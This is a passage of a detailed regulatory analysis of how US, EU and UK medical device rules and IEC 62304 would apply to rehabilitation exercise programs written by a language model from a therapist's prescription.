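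The first committee draft of 2025 contained new requirements for AI planning. But IntuitionLabs, citing the German electrical engineering association VDE, reports that the working draft of July 2026 puts the AI material in an annex that creates no new obligations. Jama Software's webinar page also describes the small role of AI in the standard as deliberate. Under the second edition, a manufacturer of AI software would thus have to plan, document and control its development, but would find little guidance on how to show that a model's output is right.

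### When the second edition might appear

The second edition is still a draft. An IEC standard normally goes through a working draft, one or more committee drafts for comment, a committee draft for voting and a final draft before publication. ISS's *Health software*, the Serbian standards institute's page for the project, shows that the working draft was approved to become a committee draft on 25 April 2025. It gives 29 May 2026 as the date for the next committee draft. *Health software*, from the German standards body DIN, also lists the second edition only as a project.

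The committee draft attracted nearly 1,500 comments, and the drafting team has to answer each of them. Kaestner and Furlong estimate that if three people spend five minutes on every comment, this alone takes about 47 working days. On 2 July 2026, the Johner Institute reported that a second committee draft would follow within weeks. It did not expect a final draft before 2028 and thought publication might slip to 2029, although IEC forecast October 2028.

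Several companies nevertheless announced that the new edition would arrive in 2026. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* gave the date as 12 August and stated that the final draft stage had begun on 22 May. MedDeviceGuide expected publication by August, and Ketryx's *How to Build AI-Enabled Medical Devices Under IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), the page for a webinar held on 9 September, still gave August as the target. These dates can't be right, because the project was still between its first and second committee drafts in July. IntuitionLabs still called the edition a draft in an update of 22 October 2026. The companies that gave August dates may have copied an old target.

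Even 2029 is uncertain, given the project's history. According to IEC, a 2018 draft did not win the approval it needed to move forward. The project that produced the 2021 draft was withdrawn around the end of 2021. Kaestner told the Jama Software audience that the earlier attempt stalled because the main parties could not agree. The current team is trying to stay close to the design specification that survived from that attempt, to avoid stopping again.

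Manufacturers therefore have to work with Edition 1.1 for now. FDA recognises this edition, and IntuitionLabs points out that a company can't declare conformity to a draft. In the EU, the Johner Institute regards Edition 1.1 as the state of the art even though it has not been harmonised. Kaestner and Furlong guess that regulators will allow about three years for the transition. If IEC publishes the second edition in 2029, some manufacturers could still be using classes A, B and C in 2032.

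## The view that this is low-risk software under a therapist's direction

IEC 62304 applies to software only if it counts as a medical device, and regulators ask less of devices that pose little risk. On one view, software that a language model writes from a therapist's prescription should be regulated lightly or not at all. Kim and colleagues' description of the system contains most of the argument for this view, though they don't discuss regulation.

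### The case for light regulation

A therapist can write any exercise on a sheet of paper and send it home with the patient without a device regulator reviewing it. If she gives the same text to a generator and the patient's headset reads it aloud, the clinical decision is still hers. Kim and colleagues distinguish this use of a language model from diagnosis, treatment planning and risk management, which require the model to reason about the patient. Their model only had to carry over the therapist's words, and it did so almost without error.

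The possible harm also looks small. No machine moves the patient's arm, and she can lower it whenever it hurts. If the program crashes, she loses an exercise session. Most of the therapists in the study thought the software was no more likely to injure her than a paper worksheet, which she will probably get instead if the software never reaches the market.

Strict rules could well keep this software off the market. In the EU, a device above the lowest class generally needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices before sale. According to the Johner Institute, these bodies are overworked, and classifying software too high delays it or keeps it from patients entirely.

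The argument is convincing for a program that only reads instructions aloud. But the programs in the study also monitored the patient and reported to her therapist. A sheet of paper does neither, so the comparison with paper applies to only part of what the programs do.

### Enforcement discretion in the United States

The main American document is FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), which is nonbinding guidance. FDA regulates software that is a device and could endanger a patient if it didn't work as intended. It does not intend to enforce the requirements for some lower-risk software that may meet the legal definition of a device, a policy it calls enforcement discretion.

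One of FDA's examples is software that uses videos or video games to encourage patients to do the exercises their physical therapy requires at home. FDA also exercises discretion over software that coaches patients with simple prompts, if they can use it safely without active professional oversight. It does the same for software that automates simple tasks for health professionals, including physical and occupational therapists. A company could argue that its programs merely prompt the patient, and that the generator saves the therapist from typing up a handout.

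The video game example is the best legal support for this view, but it is only one line long. Many exercise games track the player's movements, and FDA doesn't specify how much tracking it would accept. Under the same policy, FDA regulates apps that use a phone's sensors to do the work of a medical device, such as measuring a tremor or the quality of chest compressions during resuscitation. It also regulates software that analyses an individual patient's data and recommends treatment to that patient.

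A program that checks whether a patient has turned her forearm far enough, and alerts her therapist if she hasn't, seems closer to the tremor app than to a video game that motivates her. Relying on the video game example would be risky, so a company would be wise to ask FDA first.

### Could the therapist's authorship exempt the software?

FDA does not treat licensed practitioners as manufacturers if they make or alter an app solely for use in their own practice. In its example, a doctor builds an app that records a patient's heart signals through a smartphone. The doctor can give the app to patients, and let colleagues in the same group practice do the same, without becoming a manufacturer. A doctor who promotes the app to other doctors may be treated as one.

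A therapist who used a general-purpose language model to write programs for her own patients might qualify. But FDA names physicians, dentists and optometrists, and the underlying statute covers practitioners licensed to prescribe or administer drugs or devices. Whether a therapist meets that description could depend on her state.

The exclusion gives much less protection to a company that sells a generator to clinics. Under the same policy, anyone who creates a system that gives users access to a device function through a subscription is a manufacturer. The company might reply that it only carries out the therapist's specifications. FDA does say that when one party writes the specifications for an app and another turns them into software, the party that wrote the specifications is normally the manufacturer.

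This reply is clever but probably wrong. FDA has in mind somebody who commissions an app for commercial distribution, whereas the therapist is treating one patient. She also specifies only the exercise, while the company chooses the language model, the sensors, the library of functions and the model's instructions for writing monitoring logic.

### The wellness and decision support exemptions

In January 2026, FDA revised two other policies that might seem to help. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that FDA's commissioner presented both as promoting innovation in artificial intelligence, although neither policy specifically mentions it.

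FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) says the agency does not intend to examine low-risk products sold only for general wellness. A company may claim that its product improves strength, endurance or coordination. It may also claim that physical activity "may help living well with" a chronic condition, if experts generally accept the connection. But it may not claim that the product treats muscle atrophy or restores a function impaired by disease.

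An app that encourages people with arthritis to stay active could perhaps meet these conditions, but software with which a therapist treats an arm weakened by a stroke could not, because the purpose of the treatment is to restore impaired function. FDA accepts some non-invasive sensors in wellness products, even ones that estimate blood pressure, so the camera is not the main obstacle. Careful advertising would not solve the problem, because FDA also excludes products whose user interface or functions give guidance intended to direct medical management.

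The other revised policy concerns clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient. In 2016, Congress exempted some of this software from the definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals from a signal acquisition system. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out two further conditions. The software must support a health professional's decisions, and the professional must be able to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

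The 2026 revision relaxes the policy for software that offers only one recommendation. FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for this software if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a phrase it does not define.

This change would help a company whose software suggests an exercise to the therapist and explains why. It would do little for generated programs, because they speak directly to the patient, and no professional judges whether each instruction makes sense before she follows it. The final report goes to the therapist, but it depends on an analysis of camera and motion-sensor data, which the exemption probably excludes. The therapist also can't review the basis for a result of "incomplete", because the report doesn't show what the program checked.

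### How heavy would American regulation be?

American law divides medical devices into three classes. All three classes are subject to FDA's general controls, which include registration, a quality system and the reporting of serious incidents. Class II devices also have special controls for their type, and most need a premarket notification, in which the manufacturer usually shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices need premarket approval.

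The federal rules for physical medicine devices (Part 890 of the device regulations) put therapeutic exercise equipment without measuring instruments in class I. Equipment with instruments that help clinicians evaluate the patient, such as an exercise bicycle with a pulse monitor, is in class II. The rules exempt both types from premarket notification.

Software that measures exercise by camera would probably belong with the measuring equipment, if it fits either type. A company might then be able to sell it without a submission to FDA, although it would still need a quality system. This exemption may be a better argument for light regulation than enforcement discretion, because it doesn't depend on treating the monitoring as unimportant. But the exemption doesn't cover a device with a new intended use, or one that relies on a fundamentally different technology from earlier devices of its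 type. FDA could reasonably decide that software that writes a new program for every patient is different enough to need a submission.

### How EU law qualifies and classifies software

EU law separates two decisions that American policy partly combines. A company first decides whether its software is a device (qualification) and then determines its class. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which every member state has representatives, publishes guidance on both and revised it in June 2025. The guidance is not binding, but the Johner Institute notes that the European Court of Justice has referred to earlier guidance of this kind in a ruling.

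MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), a working draft of the revision from May 2025, states that the risk of harm is not a criterion for qualification. Software qualifies if it does more with data than store, transmit or simply search it, if it does so for the benefit of individual patients, and if it has a medical purpose. An app that sends a patient a PDF worksheet probably fails the first condition. A generated program meets all three, however harmless it is, because it analyses camera data to treat one patient.

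The draft includes a closely related example, software that recommends personalised rehabilitation exercises to relieve pain from a musculoskeletal condition. A company could object that this software chooses the exercises, whereas in its own product the therapist does. But a therapist's control over the content doesn't seem to prevent software from being a device, because the draft also counts virtual reality software for post-traumatic stress disorder as a device, even though a therapist may configure what the patient sees. The Estonian edition of the published guidance, MDCG's *Juhised tarkvara kvalifitseerimiseks ja liigitamiseks* (2025), confirms that the revision added an example of software intended for treatment.

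The class then depends mainly on Rule 11 of the regulation:

- Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is class IIa. It rises to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors physiological processes is class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital parameters whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
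- All other software is class I.

The Johner Institute gives the best argument for putting exercise software in class I. Software that guides a patient through an exercise carries out a treatment somebody has already chosen, so it does not provide information for a therapeutic decision. The institute lists software for "instructing specific strength and movement exercises" as an example. Its rule of thumb is that software belongs in class I if only patients use it and it doesn't monitor physiological processes.

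MDCG reads the rule much more broadly. The draft describes providing information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions as characteristic of all medical device software, so class IIa becomes the normal result. The draft's two examples of class I software are an app that helps a user conceive and one that turns symbols into speech. The Johner Institute objects that MDCG is trying to fix a badly written rule with interpretations that the regulation doesn't support.

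The institute has the better argument about the wording of Rule 11. The last line of the rule would be almost pointless if nearly all medical software belonged in class IIa or above. But the dispute makes little difference to the system in the study, because therapists use it too. Kim and colleagues describe the reports as a way for clinicians to adjust therapy, for example by changing the difficulty or introducing new exercises. The software therefore provides information for therapeutic decisions, which would probably put it in class IIa on either reading.

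It is less clear whether the software also monitors a physiological process. Lifting a cup is a voluntary movement, while MDCG lists vital processes such as breathing and heart rate. The range of motion in an injured joint is perhaps closer to a physiological process. A company whose reports already put its software in class IIa would not need to settle this question.

Some exercise software could fall into a still higher class. MDCG's draft includes a table that assigns a class based on the seriousness of the patient's condition and the importance of the information. The class is always IIa for a condition that is not serious, but it is IIb for a serious condition if the information is used to treat or diagnose. A company that sells software for stroke recovery should therefore be ready to explain why class IIa is enough.

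Rule 22 separately puts treatment devices in class III if they have a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. In the draft's example, software that adapts the treatment of depression to its own diagnostic results is class III, but it is class IIa if a specialist decides on the therapy after seeing the result. A generated program that waits for a movement and then gives the next prescribed instruction doesn't diagnose anything in the ordinary sense. But if a company let the software assess the patient's weakness and make the exercises harder by itself, the company would lose much of the protection it now gets from the therapist's role.

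Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on older EU directives that had no equivalent of Rule 11. Exercise software with a medical purpose would still be a medical device there, but more of it could be in class I. The British government has planned to move more software into higher classes, so this difference may not last. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

### Which features matter most

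The study's system combines several functions that a company could sell separately. The table shows how American and EU regulators would probably treat each function if the company sold it for rehabilitation.

| What the software does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the patient the therapist's worksheet | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| Reads the instructions aloud and waits for the patient to say she is ready | Possibly a device, but FDA might not enforce the rules | Probably a device, class I for the Johner Institute and class IIa for MDCG |
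| Sends the therapist a video of the session without analysing it | Little or no regulation | Probably not a device |
| Judges by camera whether the patient has completed a movement, and times the next instruction accordingly | Probably a regulated device, perhaps exempt from premarket notification | Probably a device, with its class in dispute |
| Reports its judgement to the therapist, who uses it to adjust treatment | Probably a regulated device | Class IIa or higher |

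A company could therefore reduce its regulatory burden by removing the monitoring. The therapist would still write the prescription, and the software would read it aloud. This would keep most of the personalisation that the therapists in the study wanted, including conditional instructions. If the therapist wanted to see how the patient was doing, the software could send her the video.

However, somebody would have to watch the videos, and a therapist with 40 patients exercising every day would not have time for many of them. Automatic monitoring is also the main advantage of exercise software over paper. The company would give up the part of its product that most needs regulation, but also the part clinics are most likely to pay for.

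Hand-written software with the same functions would get much the same results in the table, since these rules depend on what the product is for and what it does. This supports the low-risk view, because a company doesn't lose an exemption by using a language model. But the therapist's authorship doesn't qualify a generated program for an exemption either. Whether her review of a program could count as verification is a separate question.

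### A device class is not a safety class

The device classes I, II and III are easy to confuse with the IEC 62304 safety classes A, B and C. A device class applies to the whole product and depends mainly on its intended use. It determines how the product reaches the market, for example whether a notified body has to assess it. A safety class applies to the software or one part of it and depends on the harm that a failure could cause. It determines how much design and testing IEC 62304 requires.

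A device's regulatory class doesn't determine its software's safety class under IEC 62304. The code that draws charts in a drug pump could be class A even though the pump is in a high device class. An exercise app in EU class I could contain class B software if a late instruction could strain a muscle and nothing outside the software made that risk acceptable. Its manufacturer wouldn't need a notified body, but would have to document the software's architecture and test its units. If regulators later moved the app to class IIa, that alone would add no tests under IEC 62304.

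A therapist's supervision can help justify a lower safety class. It has less effect on the device class, which her use of the reports may even raise.

The Johner Institute suggests using the IEC 62304 decision tree as preliminary guidance for judging whether software is harmless enough for EU class I. It adds that the company should ignore any protective measures inside the software when judging this. For an exercise program, the company would therefore not count a time limit on holds if the same program enforces it.

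A low device class also has fewer advantages than it may appear to. FDA warns that a class I device is not necessarily "low risk" under its wellness policy. In the EU, according to the Johner Institute, the requirements for software and its documentation are almost the same in every class. A company whose software was placed in class I would avoid an outside assessment, but it would still have to document how it had developed and tested its software, including the programs that the generator had not yet written.

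## The view that the generator is the device and each program is its output

A company that sold the Californian system would have to decide which product to submit to regulators. It could submit the generator, together with the headset, the sensors and the vision models. On this view, regulators should assess that whole system once and treat each program as its output, like the results from a blood analyser.

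FDA came close to this view in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. The agency was thinking mainly of software that gives advice or holds conversations, so its ideas need some adapting before they apply to a device that writes programs.

### The comparison with planning software

Radiotherapy is the best comparison. A doctor prescribes a radiation dose for a tumour and sets limits for the organs around it. Planning software then uses a scan of the patient to calculate the angles, shapes and strengths of the beams. Every plan is new, and the treatment machine follows it directly, but nobody regards a plan as a new medical device. The manufacturer shows that the software calculates doses correctly, and hospitals then use it for patients unknown to the manufacturer.

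An exercise generator similarly turns a clinician's prescription into instructions for a machine. Managing every program as a separate product would also be hard. If 500 therapists each wrote four prescriptions a day, the company would have 2,000 new products daily. These programs would share a system prompt, a function library and the vision models, so correcting a fault in one of these parts would correct it for every later program.

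But medical physicists at hospitals routinely check individual plans before treatment instead of relying on the manufacturer's testing alone. For a complex plan, they may recalculate the dose with a second program or measure it by aiming the beams at a test object. The comparison therefore supports assessing the planning software once, but not sending each output to the patient unchecked, which is what the Californian team did with the generated code.

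### FDA's discussion paper

FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* on 18 August 2026 and invited comments until 19 October. FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. A company can't rely on the paper in a submission. FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

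Formal policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm compares the new discussion paper with FDA's 2019 paper on AI devices in general, which led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance years later. In the meantime, FDA made policy through individual decisions, accepting the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

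The FDA may already have made its first such decision on generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a firm that builds medical software and prepares FDA submissions, reports that the agency cleared a device called UpDoc in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside", with a clinician supervising. However, MedTech Dive reported after the FDA's discussion paper came out that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Even if Innolitics is right, UpDoc is a weak precedent for a generator, because it resembles Google's physiotherapy proposal, in which decisions follow fixed rules, more than a system that writes new rules for each patient.

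FDA is reconsidering its methods mainly because generative AI has so many possible inputs and outputs. Developers normally test software on a representative sample of both, but for generative AI the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (the paper, quoted in Eglovitch (2026), *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). A generator certainly has this problem, because it accepts any sentence a therapist might write.

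FDA would therefore evaluate the "final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed", not the foundation model (the general-purpose AI model inside the device) by itself. The Californian results support this choice, because the vision models caused more monitoring errors than invented conditions did, and a company that tested only the language model would have missed the vision models' errors.

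FDA's reference to the final user-facing device is ambiguous for a generator, because the therapist uses the generator and the patient uses the program. The more natural reading is probably the whole system as the company sells it, since that is the only thing the company can configure and evaluate before a sale. But someone who wanted a separate check of every program could argue that the device is the program on the patient's headset.

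### The generator on FDA's two risk axes

FDA suggests judging the risk of a function on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

- giving information without directing anyone, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event
- directing an action, such as strongly urging a patient to seek emergency care
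- taking an action, such as prescribing a drug, under a health professional's supervision
- taking an action with full autonomy

The second axis is how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output could be. In one FDA example given by Innolitics, advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low while advice on adjusting an insulin dose ranks high, although both are only information. In another, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with the same degree of autonomy.

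In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the axes with the two parts of risk in ISO 14971, probability and severity. As a device acts more independently, fewer people can catch its errors, so harm becomes more likely.

A generated program's instructions belong in the second position on the first axis. The therapist chose the exercise, but the patient hears "raise the cup" from the software and does it. FDA judges an instruction by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive.

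The monitoring is harder to place on the consequences axis. A result of "complete" only gives information, but FDA is considering placing measurement and signal processing higher on the axis because users often can't check the basis of a result. This concern applies to exercise software because the therapist doesn't see the session, and a patient who has done the movement correctly can't tell why the program won't accept it. A wrong measurement can also cause the program to give an instruction at the wrong time.

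FDA may also rank patient-facing functions as higher risk, since patients are less able to judge an output. This seems a smaller problem for exercise than for drug advice, because a patient can usually feel when a movement hurts, though a stroke patient who has lost sensation in the arm may not.

The severity of the consequences depends on which patients the company includes in the intended use. For the patient in the Californian study, a late instruction might cause a sore or strained muscle, which is near the limited end of the axis. Somebody who had a tendon repaired two weeks ago could tear it by pulling too hard, which is much more serious. A company selling to both groups would presumably have to plan for the patients with repaired tendons.

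It would then find that the position has no definite effect. Covington points out that FDA doesn't explain what evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to device classes I, II and III. The grid also doesn't determine whether a function is a medical device.

### Assessing a device like a clinician

FDA's proposal for evaluation before sale borrows from how clinicians are assessed. Innolitics lists three works FDA cites for this idea: a 2026 article by Patel and Blumenthal, a licensing proposal from the same year by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, and a 2025 paper by Freyer and colleagues. Eglovitch quotes FDA's summary of two recent studies, which found generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for current device regulation to evaluate effectively. The studies propose a system modelled on medical careers, with training, licensing examinations, supervised practice,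 periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

A similar article appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. According to Dattani's summary in *From Software to Practitioner* (2025), clinicians already use general-purpose language models that probably meet the definition of a medical device but remain largely unregulated. The article recommends licensing as a more agile approach.

Nobody tests a doctor on every case she will meet. Examiners sample her knowledge, senior colleagues watch her treat patients, and she then practises more independently under a licence that the authorities can withdraw. A company can't test an open-ended device on every input either, so on this view, testing it on a good sample and then supervising its use should be enough.

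This works only if performance on the sample predicts performance on everything else. That is a reasonable assumption for doctors, because one who does well on hard cases can usually manage the easier ones in the same field. AI systems have less even abilities. The Californian generator delivered almost every instruction correctly but misjudged the patient's response to about one in nine. A therapist who gave instructions that reliably would rarely be so bad at judging whether the patient had followed them.

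FDA adopts the idea only in outline and divides the evaluation into two stages. The first, benchmarking, tests the finished device on a large set of prepared cases, without involving patients. The company would set its methods and pass marks in advance, and the experts judging the answers would be independent of both the company and the model's developer. According to Innolitics, FDA would expect the same independence if another language model did the judging.

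The paper lists ten abilities to test, in four groups. For each group, the last column of the table gives a possible test of an exercise generator.

| Group | Abilities that FDA lists | Possible test for an exercise generator |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty | Does the generator warn the therapist that its sensors can't monitor "Stop if there is any pain"? |
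| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and accuracy on the task, gathering and analysing information, handling quantities, communicating clearly | Does "Hold each position for 3 seconds" produce a three-second hold with a sensible rule for when it begins? |
| Generalizability | Consistent results across repeated runs and rewordings, and across groups of people | Does the rule stay the same if the therapist writes "count to three"? |
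| Agentic ability | Planning safely, noticing errors in its tools, leaving irreversible steps to a human | Does the program notice when the camera loses sight of the arm? |

FDA doesn't expect every element to apply to every device. Gathering information, for example, matters much less for a generator that receives a finished prescription than for software that asks patients about their symptoms.

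The second stage, clinical confirmation, tests the device under real or realistic conditions. FDA describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigor:

1. running the device on inputs from past patients
2. running it alongside real care without letting its output affect treatment ("shadow deployment")
3. having it deal with actors trained to portray patients
4. having clinicians judge its performance on real cases
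5. a prospective clinical study, sometimes with patients assigned at random

Kim and colleagues' experiment with a standardized patient used the third approach. Shadow deployment would also suit a generator, with some adjustment. The therapist could give the instructions herself in the clinic while the program silently monitored the patient, and the company could then compare the program's judgements with hers. FDA does not think every device needs a prospective study.

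Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, and doubts whether new names will help. Her more serious criticism is that FDA doesn't discuss how a company should write requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Pass marks have to come from requirements, so this question arguably comes first.

Some requirements on a generator could cover every program it writes. One might be that monitoring logic must never check for a condition the therapist didn't prescribe, which would rule out the ten invented conditions. But no general requirement can set how far a forearm has to turn, because the right angle depends on the exercise and the patient.

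### Monitoring after release

FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. The manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs, and watch for a decline in performance. Other software might do some of this monitoring, though Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that somebody would have to evaluate that software too.

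Innolitics strongly favours the exchange. It argues that a study before release measures one version of a device in one group of people, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is a fair point, although the firm's clients would benefit from cheaper submissions. Lenz is more sceptical because, in her experience, FDA has been reluctant to accept data collected after release, even though it has offered to in earlier guidance.

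Most of the likely injuries from exercise software are minor, which may make it suitable for monitoring. But monitoring only works if somebody can recognise an error, and reviewers can't tell from a report of "incomplete" whether the patient or the program was at fault. To find out, they would need recordings of patients exercising at home, and patients would have to agree to them. The company could start with instructions that many patients apparently fail to complete.

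### Confidential files on foundation models

Few medical device makers will train their own language model, and a company that uses another firm's model might know little about how that firm trained or tested it. FDA asks whether model developers could voluntarily submit this information to the agency in a confidential "Foundation Model Device Master File". With the developer's permission, device companies could then refer to the file in their own submissions without seeing its contents.

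Hall Render says a file might contain the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known limitations and failures, its results on health-related benchmarks, its safeguards and the developer's commitments about updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The company selling the device would still have to show that the finished product was safe and effective.

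For an exercise generator, the commitments about updates would probably be the most useful part, because a new version of the model could write different programs from the same prescriptions. The health benchmarks would help less, because a model can answer medical questions well and still write a bad rule for detecting when a palm faces up. FDA recognises that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information and asks what would make the files useful.

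### Disagreements in the comments

People and organisations submitted more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists. They came from patients, health providers and device companies, as Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

One dispute is over responsibility. FDA had asked how manufacturers should share monitoring with clinicians, hospitals and others (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). Hospitals and medical groups took much the same position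 in an earlier consultation on AI devices, MedTech Dive reported.

Only the company can change the system prompt or rerun the benchmarks, which fits the view that the generator is the device. But the company would still need therapists' help, because only the therapist who wrote an unclear prescription knows what she meant by it.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes as a way to plan risk management and evidence. It opposes using them as a new classification system in disguise, and it worries that a small difference in how a company describes its device could greatly change the requirements. It asks for objective criteria with worked examples.

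The Chamber also objects to assuming that software is riskier because patients use it. It would judge risk by whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it. This test would not help the Californian system much, because the therapist writes the prescription but nobody reviews the finished program before the patient uses it.

The Chamber's objection to the word "competency" is more persuasive. It wants companies to test the particular tasks a device performs, because a general finding of competence could suggest abilities the device doesn't have. For example, a single score for delivering instructions and monitoring them could have hidden how unreliable the monitoring was.

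Others disagree about whether FDA needs new rules. In an earlier round of comments, the industry group AdvaMed argued that FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025). Lenz thinks that the proposals for development and evaluation before sale fit existing processes, but that those for monitoring afterwards may require new legal powers.

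### The British regulator's position

In 2023, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device, but that one a developer adapts or promotes for a medical purpose probably is. In 2024, the agency started the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies on how to show that difficult AI products are safe. The pilot included a tool that uses a language model and clinical guidelines to answer questions.

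For exercise software, the MHRA's distinction suggests that the device is the adapted system, with its medical purpose and system prompt, rather than the general-purpose model inside it. The distinction doesn't settle whether each program the system writes is also a device.

### What a good average means for one patient

A benchmark estimates how often a generator makes mistakes, but it can't identify the patients who will receive a faulty program. In the Californian study, about one instruction in 40 had an invented condition. If such errors are independent, a program with ten instructions has a 22% chance of containing at least one:

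1 − (39/40)^10 ≈ 0.22.

If a newer model made this error in only one instruction in 1,000, about 1% of its programs would still contain it. A company whose customers produced 2,000 programs a day would send out roughly 20 faulty ones daily, even though its error rate per instruction would look excellent in a submission.

A mistake in a program also lasts longer than a mistake in a conversation. A chatbot that gives a patient bad advice may well answer differently the next time she asks, but a faulty program repeats its mistake whenever the same conditions arise, perhaps twice a day for six weeks. The repetition makes the mistake easier to notice, and replacing that one program ends it, provided the patient or therapist realises the software is to blame.

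Choosing the test cases is also difficult. Kim and colleagues used ten exercise goals and one patient profile. Therapists who got used to a generator that accepted any instruction would probably try more unusual ones, so a benchmark written before release would gradually become less representative. FDA recognises this problem with public benchmarks, as well as the risk that a model was trained on the test cases. Repeating the tests with recent prescriptions from clinics would help, but some patients would already have used the resulting programs by then.

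### When the output is code

A clinician can read a written answer in full before acting on it, but can see what a program does only when it runs, and its behavior depends on what the patient does. Suppose the model made a mistake in the code for moving the container closer if the tongs are too heavy. The mistake would affect only the weaker patients for whom the therapist had added the instruction, and the program would work correctly for everyone else.

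Faults can also carry over from one step to the next. If a program doesn't reset its count after the first set of arm raises, it might end the second set after one repetition. Written advice can't go wrong this way. None of FDA's ten elements deals specifically with mistakes in model-written code, and most therapists couldn't find such mistakes by reading the code.

The comparison with radiotherapy is weakest when it comes to checking individual outputs. A radiotherapy plan is a set of values in a fixed format, and the machine applies the same rules to every plan, so a second program can recalculate the dose for any patient. Each generated program contains its own rules, so a checker would first have to work out what those rules were meant to be.

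A generated program is easier to test than a conversation because it stays the same once the model has written it. FDA worries that a chatbot that begins with general information may drift into giving instructions as the conversation goes on. The company could test each finished program before the patient's first session and make that test part of the generator. Regulators could still treat the generator as the device if they required such a test.

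IEC 62304 could still apply to a program that is called an output, because the standard covers scripts that another program runs. An auditor could therefore ask for the requirements, test results and release record of the program on a particular patient's headset.

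## The view that each generated program is new software to be verified and released

Read literally, the rules suggest that each generated program is new medical device software. If so, a company that sold the system would need a release record for every program. The Californian team had no such records, but it was running a study and had nothing on the market.

### The case for the literal reading

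A generated program runs on the patient's headset, is meant to treat her arm, and contains rules that nobody had written before her therapist prescribed the exercise. If a programmer had written the same code for the same patient, few people would doubt that it was medical device software. IEC 62304 contains no exception for machine-written code.

EU law leaves little room for an exception either. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) says that any product that meets the definition of a device must carry the CE mark, with which a manufacturer declares that a device complies with EU law, unless it is an in-house, custom-made or investigational device or an authority has granted a special exemption. These exceptions do not include the output of another device. If the generator is regarded as the device, the program may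 be part of it and share its CE mark, but the manufacturer would then have declared conformity for code that did not yet exist.

Under the same guidance, a written protocol is not a device, whether on paper or in a digital file. The group was thinking of procedures that hospitals share with each other, but a therapist's prescription seems no different, so "Hold each position for 3 seconds" is not a device while it is only text. A patient who reads that instruction on paper counts the seconds herself, whereas a generated program containing the same words controls the timing of her movement.

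### One prescription, clause by clause

As an example, the table shows the work that the main steps of IEC 62304 would involve for Therapist 20's forearm exercise. Clause numbers are from Edition 1.1. The architecture and unit rows would apply only if the program were in class B or C.

| Step | What the study's system produced | What a manufacturer could automate | What would need a person |
|---|---|---|---|
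| Requirements (5.2) | The therapist's instructions, almost word for word | A plain list of the rules the program applies, such as the angle at which the palm counts as facing up | The therapist confirms that these rules are what she meant |
| Architecture (5.3) | The same cycle in every program: instruct, monitor, record, continue | A check that the program follows this cycle and calls only permitted functions | An engineer designs the cycle once and reviews any exceptions |
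| Unit (5.5) | The code that detects the three-second hold, without a separate check | A search for missing time limits, loops that never end and conditions absent from the prescription | An engineer examines whatever the search flags as doubtful |
| System test (5.7) | A program that compiled, but no test of it before the session | Replays of recorded holds slightly shorter and longer than three seconds | Someone decides the right result for a movement with no earlier recordings |
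| Known anomalies (5.8.2) | No list | A list of known faults in the vision models and library, plus any failed tests | Someone judges whether this patient can safely use the program despite them |
| Release record (5.8) | No record | A dated file of the tests, results and approval | Someone with the authority to do so approves the release |
| Version identity (8.1) | The text of the prescription and the program | A number linking both to the exact model, system prompt and library | An engineer sets up the numbering once |

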